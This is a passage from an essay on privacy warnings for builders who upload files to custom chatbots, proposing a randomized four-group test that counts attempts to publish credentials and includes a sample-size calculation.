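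OpenAI plans to remove each label once its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, which should help keep the labels rare enough to notice. OpenAI describes the labels as covering network-related features, which seems to leave out the knowledge files that a builder uploads. A similar label beside the button for sharing a chatbot, with a list of these files and a way to remove them, would warn builders too.

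Watch Mode, another of OpenAI's safeguards, depends more on the user's attention. As OpenAI described it in 2025, the agent pauses on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, if the user switches to another browser tab. This ensures that the page is open, but the user may not be reading it.

### A test that counts what builders upload

Self-reports are a poor measure of whether a warning works. In Yan's experiment, all three groups reported a high sense of control, although one group blocked far fewer excessive actions than the others. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that seven participants felt more cautious after using a privacy panel in a chatbot. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether they were still careful about what they typed a month later.

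An operator could measure behaviour directly by randomly assigning new builders to one of four groups:

1. No upload warning.
2. The 2023 wording in its original layout.
3. The new wording in the original layout.
4. The new wording with the new buttons.

Comparing the third group with the second would show the effect of the words, and comparing the fourth with the third would show the effect of the buttons. When a builder presses "publish", a scanner checks the files and system prompt and records whether they contain credentials or personal details. In all four groups, the platform then holds back anything risky and tells the builder why, so that the experiment doesn't make anyone's password public.

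The main result should be the share of all builders in each group who tried to publish sensitive material, counting those who gave up at the warning in the total. Counting only those who reached "publish" could make a good warning look bad if careful builders gave up and careless ones continued. The scanner has to check the system prompt as well as the files, because some builders may respond to a warning about files by pasting the same data into the prompt. The operator should also count how many harmless files people remove, as Hossain and colleagues did with harmless requests.

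Only a builder's first chatbot should count towards the main result, because builders will learn from the scanner's message. Their later uploads can show whether the warning loses its effect over several weeks.

The test needs many builders because credentials are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

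7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If 1.6% of builders would normally include a credential and the warning cuts that by 40%, to 0.96%, each group needs about 4,800 people. If the operator counts every kind of sensitive material and the normal rate is 8%, about 900 per group would be enough. A large platform could probably recruit either number.

Outside researchers could run a smaller test by paying people to build a chatbot from a folder of invented business documents, including a client fee list and a dummy key, and recording which files they upload. But participants would have little reason to protect an invented client. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 laboratory study in which 53% of participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. A test with invented documents would therefore probably understate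 how many builders heed a warning, though it could still show which version of the warning works best.
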